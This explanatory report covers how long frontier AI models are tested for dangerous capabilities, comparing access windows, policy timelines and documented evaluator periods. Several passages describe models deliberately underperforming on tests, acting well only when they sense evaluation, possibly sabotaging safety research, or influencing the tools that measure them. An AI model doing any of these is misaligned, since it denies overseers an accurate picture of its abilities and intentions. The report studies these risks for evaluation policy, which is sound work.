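# How long it takes to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities

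## What is tested, and which time is counted

Dangerous capability testing checks whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) do much of this testing themselves before release, and often invite outside evaluators to do some of it. Estimates of how long it takes vary widely. The simplest assessments take days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most evaluation methods. Under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give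 the US government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Experiments with human participants take longer still, and one could well take more than a year from the first plan to the published result.

Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about how much testing is enough, but a good part of it comes from people counting different things.

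### What the tests are for

Several large developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities that would make a model too risky to release without extra safeguards. A typical one is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. The tests check whether a model has such a capability. If it does, the developer may add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or hold it back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists a common commitment to stop deployment if a capability of concern appears before the right protections are in place.

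Testers therefore need some idea of how the harm would come about. They work with specialists to identify what currently stops people from causing it. If the specialists think a lack of hands-on laboratory skill prevents most amateurs from producing a pathogen, the testers need to find out whether the model can make up for that lack. They would learn little from a high score on textbook biology.

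The Frontier Model Forum describes an order in which developers can test a model. They can start by comparing the new model with an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model is clearly stronger, they can look at the specific obstacles that specialists have identified. If no obstacle seems to remain, they can simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous materials. In practice, developers often mix these steps or run them at the same time.

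A model first learns from a very large body of data (pre-training) and then goes through further training that shapes how it responds (post-training). Much of the testing happens late in training or between the end of training and release, since a model may do badly on an earlier test simply because it has not yet had post-training. Some risks arise before release, because a model that takes unexpected actions on its own could cause trouble inside the company, and a sophisticated adversary could steal an unreleased model. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires access to the model, so developers can leave tests for it until closer to release. Testing may also continue after release, as METR notes in its survey of company policies.

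### Four methods

An automated evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores, with little human work per run. Once a suite exists, testers can run it on every new model and compare the results, such as how many of a hundred practice hacking exercises each model solves. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such scores often connect only indirectly to real-world risk. Hacking exercises, for instance, cover a limited part of what an actual attack involves.

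Capability elicitation is the work of finding the best a model can do on a task by adjusting its prompts, tools and computing budget and by training it further. Much of the effort can go into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which it can try something, look at the result and try again. For example, testers might check whether a model that failed to break into a test server succeeds once it has a command line and ten times as many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that without elicitation, evaluators risk underestimating what a model can do. Testers do elicitation to make the results of their other tests more informative, and rarely as a separate test.

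In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for harmful uses or failures without needing a fixed list of questions. A virologist, for example, might test whether the model can talk someone through the step where beginners usually fail, and could spend hours following up a worrying answer. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to include in a test suite, but it takes up the time of people who are hard to hire.

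A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that tested whether beginners get further in a laboratory with a model than with ordinary internet access alone. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of tasks. The research paper on the trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), explains why benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are not enough. They can show that a model has expert-level knowledge, but not whether a novice would manage to get that knowledge out of the model and use it over a long and messy task.

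### Which version of the model

A model usually exists in many versions in the months before its release, and the choice of version affects both what testers can find and when they can begin.

Evaluators can start testing before the final model exists if they receive a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 as well as the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). However, further training may change the model, so a reassuring result on a checkpoint may not hold for the released version.

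A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer requests without refusing. Evaluators test it, even though the public will never use it, because a refusal hides what the model knows. If an ordinary model declines to explain how to modify a virus, the tester learns about its safeguards but not about its knowledge of virology, and a determined user may later find a way around the refusal. The European Commission therefore says that evaluation teams should, where appropriate, get access to a helpful-only version if one exists. The technology news site The Next Web reported in 2026 that developers frequently send the US government's testing centre versions with reduced safeguards.

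Tests on a helpful-only model measure what the model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. To find out how well those protections work, testers have to examine the version that includes them, so a full assessment can easily involve two rounds of work.

### Preparation time, access window and working time

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator spends six months building a suite of hacking tasks. A developer then gives the evaluator ten days with a new model before its release. A weekend takes up two of those days, a faulty connection takes two more, and writing the report takes the last two, which leaves four days for testing.

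So how long did the test take? There are three defensible answers:

- Six months of preparation time, meaning the time before the model arrives, in which evaluators build tasks, recruit people and gain approvals.
- Ten days of access window, meaning the calendar period in which the evaluator can use the model before release.
- Four days of working time, meaning the testing that the evaluator actually did.

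Which of these times matters depends on why one is asking. A developer worried about a delayed launch will care about the ten-day access window, but less so if other launch work fills the same days. Someone deciding how far to trust the result should look at the four days and how many people worked during them. The six months matter most to an organisation that wants to test for a risk for the first time.

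Preparation also differs from the rest of the work because evaluators can sometimes reuse it. Once they have built the hacking suite, they may need to make only small changes for the next model, until models become so good at the tasks that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Reuse saves less time in trials with human participants, because each new trial needs people to take part and staff to run it. Such studies take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which presents a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

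It is often unclear which of these times a published figure refers to. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published access periods with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so the list is a starting point at best. Miclchen cautions that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation, a caveat that applies well beyond this list.

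The estimates that opened this section also count different periods, so ranking them on a single scale from fast to slow would be a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum counts its longer assessments from the moment testers receive the model, so its figure excludes the time spent building the tests. The European Commission's estimate includes some preparation, since it covers designing or adapting an evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. The White House figure is an upper limit on the period of access before the model is released to selected partners, which may happen before the public launch. The eight weeks of the Active Site trial cover only the participants' time in the laboratory.

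### What makes a test credible

Testers can finish sooner by testing less, so an estimate of how long testing takes means little without a standard for the result. A credible test would probably detect the capability in a model that has it, and other people can check how the testers ran it.

The first condition guards against false negatives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a false negative as a case where a dangerous capability exists but remains undetected. In a false positive, evaluators overestimate what the model can do, which can delay a harmless product. But after a false negative, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, believing that the tests support this decision.

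False negatives are hard to avoid because failure is weaker evidence than success. If a model breaks into a realistic test server even once, without using a shortcut that wouldn't exist in the real world, it has that ability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also happen because the scaffold was poor, the model refused, a software bug ended the run, or the model deliberately underperformed ("sandbagging").

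Testers may also miss a capability because they stopped too early. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 5%, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. It takes around sixty attempts to bring that figure below 5%, and an attacker may be willing to make that many. Extra attempts only reduce the risk of missing a capability by chance. If the scaffold is limiting the model, sixty attempts may still all fail.

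A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard enough to elicit it. The European Commission says evaluators should at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. A week of prompting might therefore give testers a good idea of what a lone amateur could get from a model, but a much poorer idea of what a well-funded team could. Results also go out of date, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for these improvements or treat their results as valid for a limited period.

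The European Commission expects rigorous evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test setting. Evaluators can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs, a close reading of what the model did, and checks that the test answers did not leak into the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Both affect whether the test would have caught the capability. Reproducibility means others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. It belongs to the second condition of credibility, that outsiders can check the work.

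The two conditions can conflict. An automated suite is comparatively easy for others to rerun, but it may miss whatever its designers did not think of. A good red-teamer may find what the suite misses, but in a long conversation that nobody else could repeat exactly.

### Three views of the time required

The practice the Frontier Model Forum describes fits the view that developers can do this testing alongside other release preparations. Charnock and colleagues are among those who think outside evaluators need weeks with a model and too often get days. METR (2026), in a post on lessons from running a human uplift trial, argues that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules and need their own schedule.

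## The view that testing fits alongside release preparations

Some people think a developer can test for dangerous capabilities while it prepares for release, so that testing delays the launch little or not at all. OpenAI argued in April 2025 that software can run many of the tests and that evaluators can begin before the model is final. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that most releases change a model only slightly and that a fixed waiting period has drawbacks of its own. The US government was then deciding how long it should have with new models before their release.

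### OpenAI's case for faster testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article and OpenAI's reply. The company said it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. It had run some tests on checkpoints that it called "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

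On this account, a shorter test can be just as thorough if software does overnight what used to take a team three weeks. The reply included no figures to show whether this had happened at OpenAI.

OpenAI also faced a complaint about fine-tuning, which here means training a copy of the model on specialised material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous it could become. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, and with an older model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, mentioned a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for this and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do. The lack of a recipe may explain why experts disagree about how to fine-tune a model for testing, but it is a weaker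 explanation for why OpenAI would leave out its newest models.

A few days after the article, OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave a fuller argument. It says that advances in reasoning (training models to work through a problem before they answer) can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. OpenAI can therefore release better models more often, and it needs tests that can keep up. The framework proposes "scalable capability evaluations" for this faster pace and "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the changes, describes the scalable part as a growing suite of automated tests and the deep dives as led by experts.

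Suppose that specialists spend six weeks probing what a model knows about growing viruses, and their judgement agrees with the suite's scores. The developer might then rely on the suite for the next few models, until the specialists return. They would do the slow work once for several releases, and it wouldn't have to fall in the weeks before a launch. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it only requires that experts don't have to start again with every model, not that software can replace them.

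It is hard to know how long the experts' check stays valid. The next model might be able to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, while the suite contains only written questions. The model's score would then understate how much it could help a beginner. OpenAI's point about reasoning makes this harder to rule out, because if new capabilities can appear without much extra training, a release that took little effort to produce may still differ a lot from the one before it.

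OpenAI also explains in the framework that it had felt able to release its earlier models because of their limitations. Its evaluations suggested that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, with or without safeguards. A fairly rough test may be enough for a model that is far below the danger level. But OpenAI wrote in the same passage that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm, so it did not expect this margin to last.

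It also expected safeguards for such systems to need more planning and coordination than measuring capabilities does. This could make testing easier to fit in, because a developer that spends longer preparing a release has more time to test. But the developer may need the test results before it knows which safeguards to build.

### How 90 days became 30

The debate in Washington was over how long the government should have a model before others received it. A draft executive order from May 2026 allowed up to 90 days. BGR Group, a lobbying firm that compared the draft with the final text, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Trump later said he "didn't like certain aspects" of it, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity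 order*. On 2 June he signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

According to The Indian Express, administration officials and industry advisers argued that the longer period of three months was too burdensome for a sector that releases models so quickly, and there were concerns that it would handicap American companies in their competition with China. A developer that released four major models a year would have one under review almost all the time if each review took 90 days, and about a third of the time if each took 30.

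BGR Group, Engadget and The Indian Express don't mention any estimate of how long the government's tests would take. The arguments they report are about burden and competitiveness. Thirty days may be enough, but the White House's choice of that number is little evidence that it is.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR Group and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win" and considered the rest of the order substantially the same as the earlier drafts. Fears remained, he wrote, that the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

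### What the order says

The White House order gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers who take part can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government early access to it. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing AI models.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The decision is based on a classified benchmarking process that assesses only cyber capabilities. The order would therefore not cover a model that could help someone produce a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

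Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a covered model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, an electricity company might use it to look for weaknesses in its own network.

Many press accounts are unclear on this point. Engadget, for example, writes that companies would share their models 30 days before making them available to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Under the order, the government could receive it on 1 September, two months before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, the government would get the model in early October, at about the same time as the partners. The order doesn't say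 whether the government would keep its access during October.

The earlier date probably makes the review easier to fit in, since the developer is likely to have more work left on the model then. But if the review causes a delay, the first people to wait are the partners who would have used the model for defence, so the delay could harm security as well as commercial interests.

The order also sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government a week would still comply with its wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. It also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that the definition is due by 1 August.

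### Sacks's argument

Sacks called the change from 90 to 30 days a "game changer" because AI laboratories could now comply "without delaying new model releases". The Indian Express quotes him as saying they could "synchronise their efforts under the EO with other pre-release activities".

He doesn't list these activities in the quoted post, but they might include building safeguards, fixing faults, writing documentation and preparing the computers that will run the model. A developer with at least a month of such work left when it hands the model over could take part without losing time. One with only two weeks left would have to wait another two weeks, which may be partly why some officials in the industry asked for 14 days.

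This argument is only about how testing would affect developers. Even if Sacks is right that 30 days of testing wouldn't delay anyone, government testers might need longer to find what they were looking for.

He also argues that the order is meant to apply only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and "not to incremental version numbers of existing models", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He said this was agreed in discussions he took part in.

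There are good reasons for this. If a new version differs from the last one mainly in writing style, a month of hacking tests would probably teach the government very little, and its testers could spend that month on a model that worries them more. The Frontier Model Forum's first step, a comparison with an older model already judged safe, also saves effort.

However, the order doesn't mention step changes. It tells the agencies to set a threshold, and a slightly improved version of a model already above a fixed threshold would also be above it. The agencies could exempt minor updates, but the order doesn't require them to. Sacks's reading therefore depends on what the officials had agreed among themselves.

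Someone also has to determine whether a model is a step change, and its version number isn't enough to tell. A short automated test suite could screen models first, with longer tests for any that stand out. This would fit Sacks's argument, since most releases would then need only the short test. But the suite could underrate a dangerous model, which would then be released without the longer tests it needed.

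Anthropic, which developed Mythos, welcomed the order as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". In the statement The Indian Express quotes, the company didn't say whether a 30-day review would fit its schedule.

### Industry objections to guaranteed evaluator time

A year earlier, under the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers were expected to give external evaluators, on request, enough time with a model, engineering support, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access.

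*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page industry paper, objected to this. The paper doesn't name its author, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

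Microsoft argued that the draft went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" for outside testing. Under those norms, developers gave selected assessors access before or after release, with strict guidelines and with restrictions to protect security and confidentiality. The company wanted the code to recognise various assessments done after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure (reporting a flaw to the developer before making it public) and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

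Testing after release doesn't delay the launch, and it lets many more people look for problems. But they would find a dangerous capability only after the public had access to it. And even if developers usually give evaluators little time, that norm doesn't show that little time is enough.

Other parts of the paper are close to what OpenAI and Sacks argued. Microsoft opposed making developers commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours, because this could lock in current methods of risk assessment when developers should be inventing better ones, including tools to automate red-teaming. It also wanted to replace the draft's six-monthly reports with reports of major changes in a model's risks.

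Google had a related worry. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which is in a file listed under Google's German subsidiary in the Lobbyregister, argued that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose sensitive intellectual property and create "bottlenecks". It doesn't specify how long evaluators should have with a model, but a bottleneck could cause delays. If only a handful of organisations could test for biological risks and every developer had to use one of them, developers might wait longer for a test than the test itself takes. One could respond by dropping the requirement, as Google wanted, or by paying for more evaluators.

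The final code nevertheless put a number on testing time, the 20 business days mentioned earlier.

### The methods and evidence behind the view

People who defend this view are mostly thinking of automated test suites. OpenAI also relies on experts, but their deep dives are periodic, so they need not delay each release. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Sacks's quoted posts mention human uplift trials. The view could therefore be right about hacking exercises that software runs and scores, but of little help to someone planning an eight-week laboratory study.

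OpenAI has published its test results alongside its releases, and its announcement lists GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 among the models covered. The first report under the new framework was for o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI, a group of its leaders reviewed the results and decided that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold in any area it tracks. For biology, that threshold is close to the typical one described earlier, which a model reaches if it can help people with basic training.

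The Financial Times reported that some testers got less than a week with o3. The published results show that OpenAI could complete an assessment on its own schedule, but they don't show that a longer assessment would have reached the same conclusion. OpenAI could test this by giving one team a week with the automated suite and another two months with the same model, including time for fine-tuning, and comparing their findings. It could also publish a checkpoint's scores next to the released model's, so that others could judge how close to identical the two were. Its reply to the newspaper and its announcement of the framework contain neither comparison.

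Sacks's claim should be easier to check. A few release schedules with start and end dates for each task would show whether developers usually have a month of other work to do. The posts that CyberScoop and The Indian Express quote don't include any schedules.

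## The view that evaluators get too little time

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only while the developer gives them access, and some have reported that they had too little time to reach a firm conclusion. A developer may have a month of other launch work left and still not give evaluators the model until the last week.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times, drawing on eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had shortened its tests and recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that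 no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

OpenAI had committed to fine-tuned misuse tests but then ran them only on older models, and these tests also require custom datasets and external experts, as The Decoder points out. More time alone would not have fixed this, since OpenAI would also have had to pay for the data and the experts.

A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model. This objection is in tension with the complaint about time, because a developer can give testers longer only by delaying the release of the finished model or by letting them start on an earlier version.

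The report compared the days that testers had with o3 to six months for GPT-4, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the Financial Times (2023) described a "red team" that probed the model over six months. OpenAI had begun recruiting these outside experts in August 2022, according to a passage of its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that miclchen quotes, but the company didn't state how long they had access. So the six months cover a whole campaign, and some members may have worked for only a few days of it, while the "days" are the time recent testers had for their evaluations. Testing time probably did fall, but these two figures are a poor guide to how much.

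A long campaign does let testers build on what they find. One GPT-4 tester got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He also used plug-ins that gave the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. The Financial Times reported that such findings allowed OpenAI to prevent these results before releasing the technology more widely. A tester with only a few days might well have stopped at the first answer, and OpenAI would have had less time to act on it.

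### What METR could not conclude

METR has expressed similar concerns. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, over five working days from 3 to 9 September 2024, finishing three days before the launch. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". This meant it did not know how much better the models might do with more work.

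Seven months later, METR tested o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that the evaluation took place "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds. METR expected the models to score higher with more elicitation.

As quoted by Miclchen, OpenAI's system card puts METR's time with the model at 15 days, and METR's own report puts it at three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI counted working days, though neither quotation confirms this. Either way, METR had considerably longer than the testers who, according to the Financial Times, got less than a week with o3. It still believed it had not seen the model's best performance.

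Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, because it makes their work easier and their results more useful. But others could check METR's remark about scaffolds by running o3 on the same tasks with a better scaffold and seeing how far the score rises. METR also said that capability testing before release is not enough by itself to manage risk, so it would presumably not be satisfied with a longer window alone.

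### Documented access periods

The table below lists the access and testing periods that developers or evaluators have disclosed. It separates the time between first access and launch from the time evaluators spent testing, since many accounts give only one. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and METR has confirmed on its site that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release. Most of the other figures come from miclchen's compilation, which ends in April 2026 and still needs checking against the original documents.

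UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. SecureBio works on biosecurity, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or act against the people who use them. A dash means the source in the last column has no information on that point.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access before launch | Time spent testing | Limits reported | Source |
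|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | No confident upper bound on capabilities | miclchen, METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, earlier checkpoint | – | – | miclchen, METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | Simple scaffolds only | miclchen, TechCrunch |
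| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Three weeks | – | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | – | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | – | Less than a week | – | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | Two weeks | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days | – | miclchen |
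| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Few scenarios, and only sabotage of safety research | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | – | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days from first checkpoint | – | Needed substantial further experiments | Anthropic, miclchen |
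| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | – | miclchen |

The only documented testing times of more than eight days are METR's, for OpenAI's models. The table doesn't show a steady decline in testing time, since METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025.

Some earlier arrangements were probably longer. Red-teamers had various versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, though miclchen notes that OpenAI didn't state how long each red-teamer had access. Google gave outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

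Many other models went through outside tests of undisclosed length, so the table may not represent the industry. The direction of any bias is unclear, because a developer might withhold an embarrassingly short testing window but might also see no reason to publish an ordinary four-week one.

Even a disclosed testing period can be hard to interpret. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, but it is unclear whether it kept its access until the launch on 7 August. The figures in the table also leave out how many people did the work, and ten people could get more done in three working days than one person could in two weeks.

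### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of an evaluator running out of time is Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo was testing for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), not for dangerous capabilities such as knowledge of weapons or hacking. But the difficulty it met could affect tests for those too.

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on the following Monday. It released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days before the launch. Miclchen adds that Apollo itself indicated that its testing window was shorter than the gap between the dates.

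In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness, and it makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If a model declines to sabotage a project and also remarks that the project looks like a test, it may have behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. A model that recognises a capability test could also hide what it can do.

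Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected developing them to take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary that it co-wrote and Anthropic published, Apollo warned readers not to treat its tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic said it remained interested in outside testing with Apollo, but didn't say in its account whether Apollo asked for more time or Anthropic offered it.

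*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried this outcome as a "procedural footnote" when it should have been "a flashing alarm". The charge of burying it seems a little unfair, since Anthropic gave the matter its own subsection and opened it by admitting that the work "did not yield conclusive results". But Anthropic did release the model without the assessment.

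The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model, Opus 4.6, and reached conclusions in three working days. It found no instances of the model sabotaging AI safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions in these tests, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But it was better at identifying which of two conversations was a test, choosing correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5.

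The institute acknowledged that this awareness complicated its results. It also noted that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research very rarely or wait until it was confident nobody would catch it.

The institute already had a set of tasks for this kind of test, but Apollo thought it would have to develop new experiments. This probably explains much of why the institute could report after three days and Apollo could not report at all. A few days may be enough to run existing tests that still work, but once they stop working, the evaluator has to develop new ones during the access window. Apollo didn't estimate how long that would have taken, so even a month might not have been enough.

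Anthropic's own staff also worked "under time pressure", and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but the concern complicates OpenAI's argument that automation can speed up testing without making it less thorough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* goes further and argues that capabilities are advancing far too fast for Anthropic to maintain its formal testing procedures.

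### Where the figure of 20 business days comes from

Two documents from 2025 say evaluators should have about four working weeks. One is the EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers to give evaluation teams enough time, depending on the risk, the evaluation method and how new that method is. Appendix 3.4 gives "a period of at least 20 business days" as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The Code uses "systemic risks" to mean large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

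The other is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to the passage miclchen quotes, "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

Neither document sets a fixed minimum. The Code allows a different period for risks and methods that need one, and the appendix doesn't explain why its example is 20 days. AEF-1 uses the stronger word, "necessary", but qualifies it with "often" and applies it only to substantially novel systems. A developer could argue under either document that a small update needs less time. Charnock and colleagues sometimes overstate the Code by writing that it requires 20 days.

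The Code is also voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission was not due to begin enforcement until 2 August 2026, after all the models in the table had come out.

Of the evaluators in the table, only METR could have had 20 business days, and only with GPT-5. There were exactly 20 weekdays from the day it received the model to the day before the launch, so it had the full 20 if it kept its access throughout. The other documented periods were shorter, some of them much shorter, than what the Code's drafters thought suitable for most evaluations. This doesn't prove that any developer broke the Code, because the Code words its example loosely.

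### What longer access would add

Charnock and colleagues give the fullest argument for longer testing periods. They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts, do some red-teaming and run public benchmarks, because the tools for these already exist. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat tests that failed.

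Suppose an evaluator's suite of hacking tests stops working on the third day because the new model writes its commands in a format the scaffold can't parse. The evaluator spends two days finding and fixing the fault. If it has the model for a week, it may get through the suite once. With four weeks, it could also read the failed attempts, improve the scaffold and run everything again to check whether the scores are reliable.

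Charnock and colleagues expect longer access to uncover more vulnerabilities and hidden capabilities, and to give governments and the public more confidence in the results. Longer access could also protect developers, since evaluators with time for further tests are less likely to overstate a risk.

The argument is based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. It doesn't include an experiment in which evaluators had the same model for different lengths of time. There are good reasons to expect that four weeks of testing would reveal more than one week, but the evidence doesn't establish how much more, or whether most of the gain would come in the second week.

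Charnock and colleagues also assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so a longer window always means more hours of expert work. A developer might reply that doubling the team could halve the time. A larger team would help with some tasks, such as reading thousands of test records, but it would help less where one step has to wait for another, as when the evaluator must fix a scaffold before running the suite again.

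They concede that developers need staff to oversee an evaluation for as long as it lasts, and that a longer one may delay the release. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, a little over ten weeks later. Four weeks of outside testing would have taken more than a third of that time.

The model may also change so much during those weeks that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Evaluators can partly deal with this by checking the model again at the end. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar with Opus 4.6 and found that its findings on an early version also appeared representative of the final model.

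A developer that can't give evaluators more time could partly compensate by giving them deeper access. For example, it could show them the model's log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question that tests dangerous knowledge. Evaluators who see only the model's replies could ask the question a hundred times and still have about a 13% chance of never seeing the right answer. With log-probabilities, they could read the 2% directly. Log-probabilities save less time on long tasks, where success depends on thousands of such choices.

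However, more access doesn't always save time. Evaluators need time to learn what they can do with it, and extensive documentation of the model's training is of little use to someone who has three days to test it. Charnock and colleagues therefore don't regard time, access and information as fully interchangeable.

### Three levels of access

They propose three levels of access to make such arrangements easier to describe. At AL1, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers and reasoning, but can't look inside it. They also get checkpoints, a helpful-only version and basic information about the model. At AL2, they can fine-tune the model on their own data and see its log-probabilities, and the developer explains its own tests in detail. At AL3, they can examine the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports. Charnock and colleagues say that outside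 evaluators have not yet tried AL3 access on closed models, which developers don't release for download.

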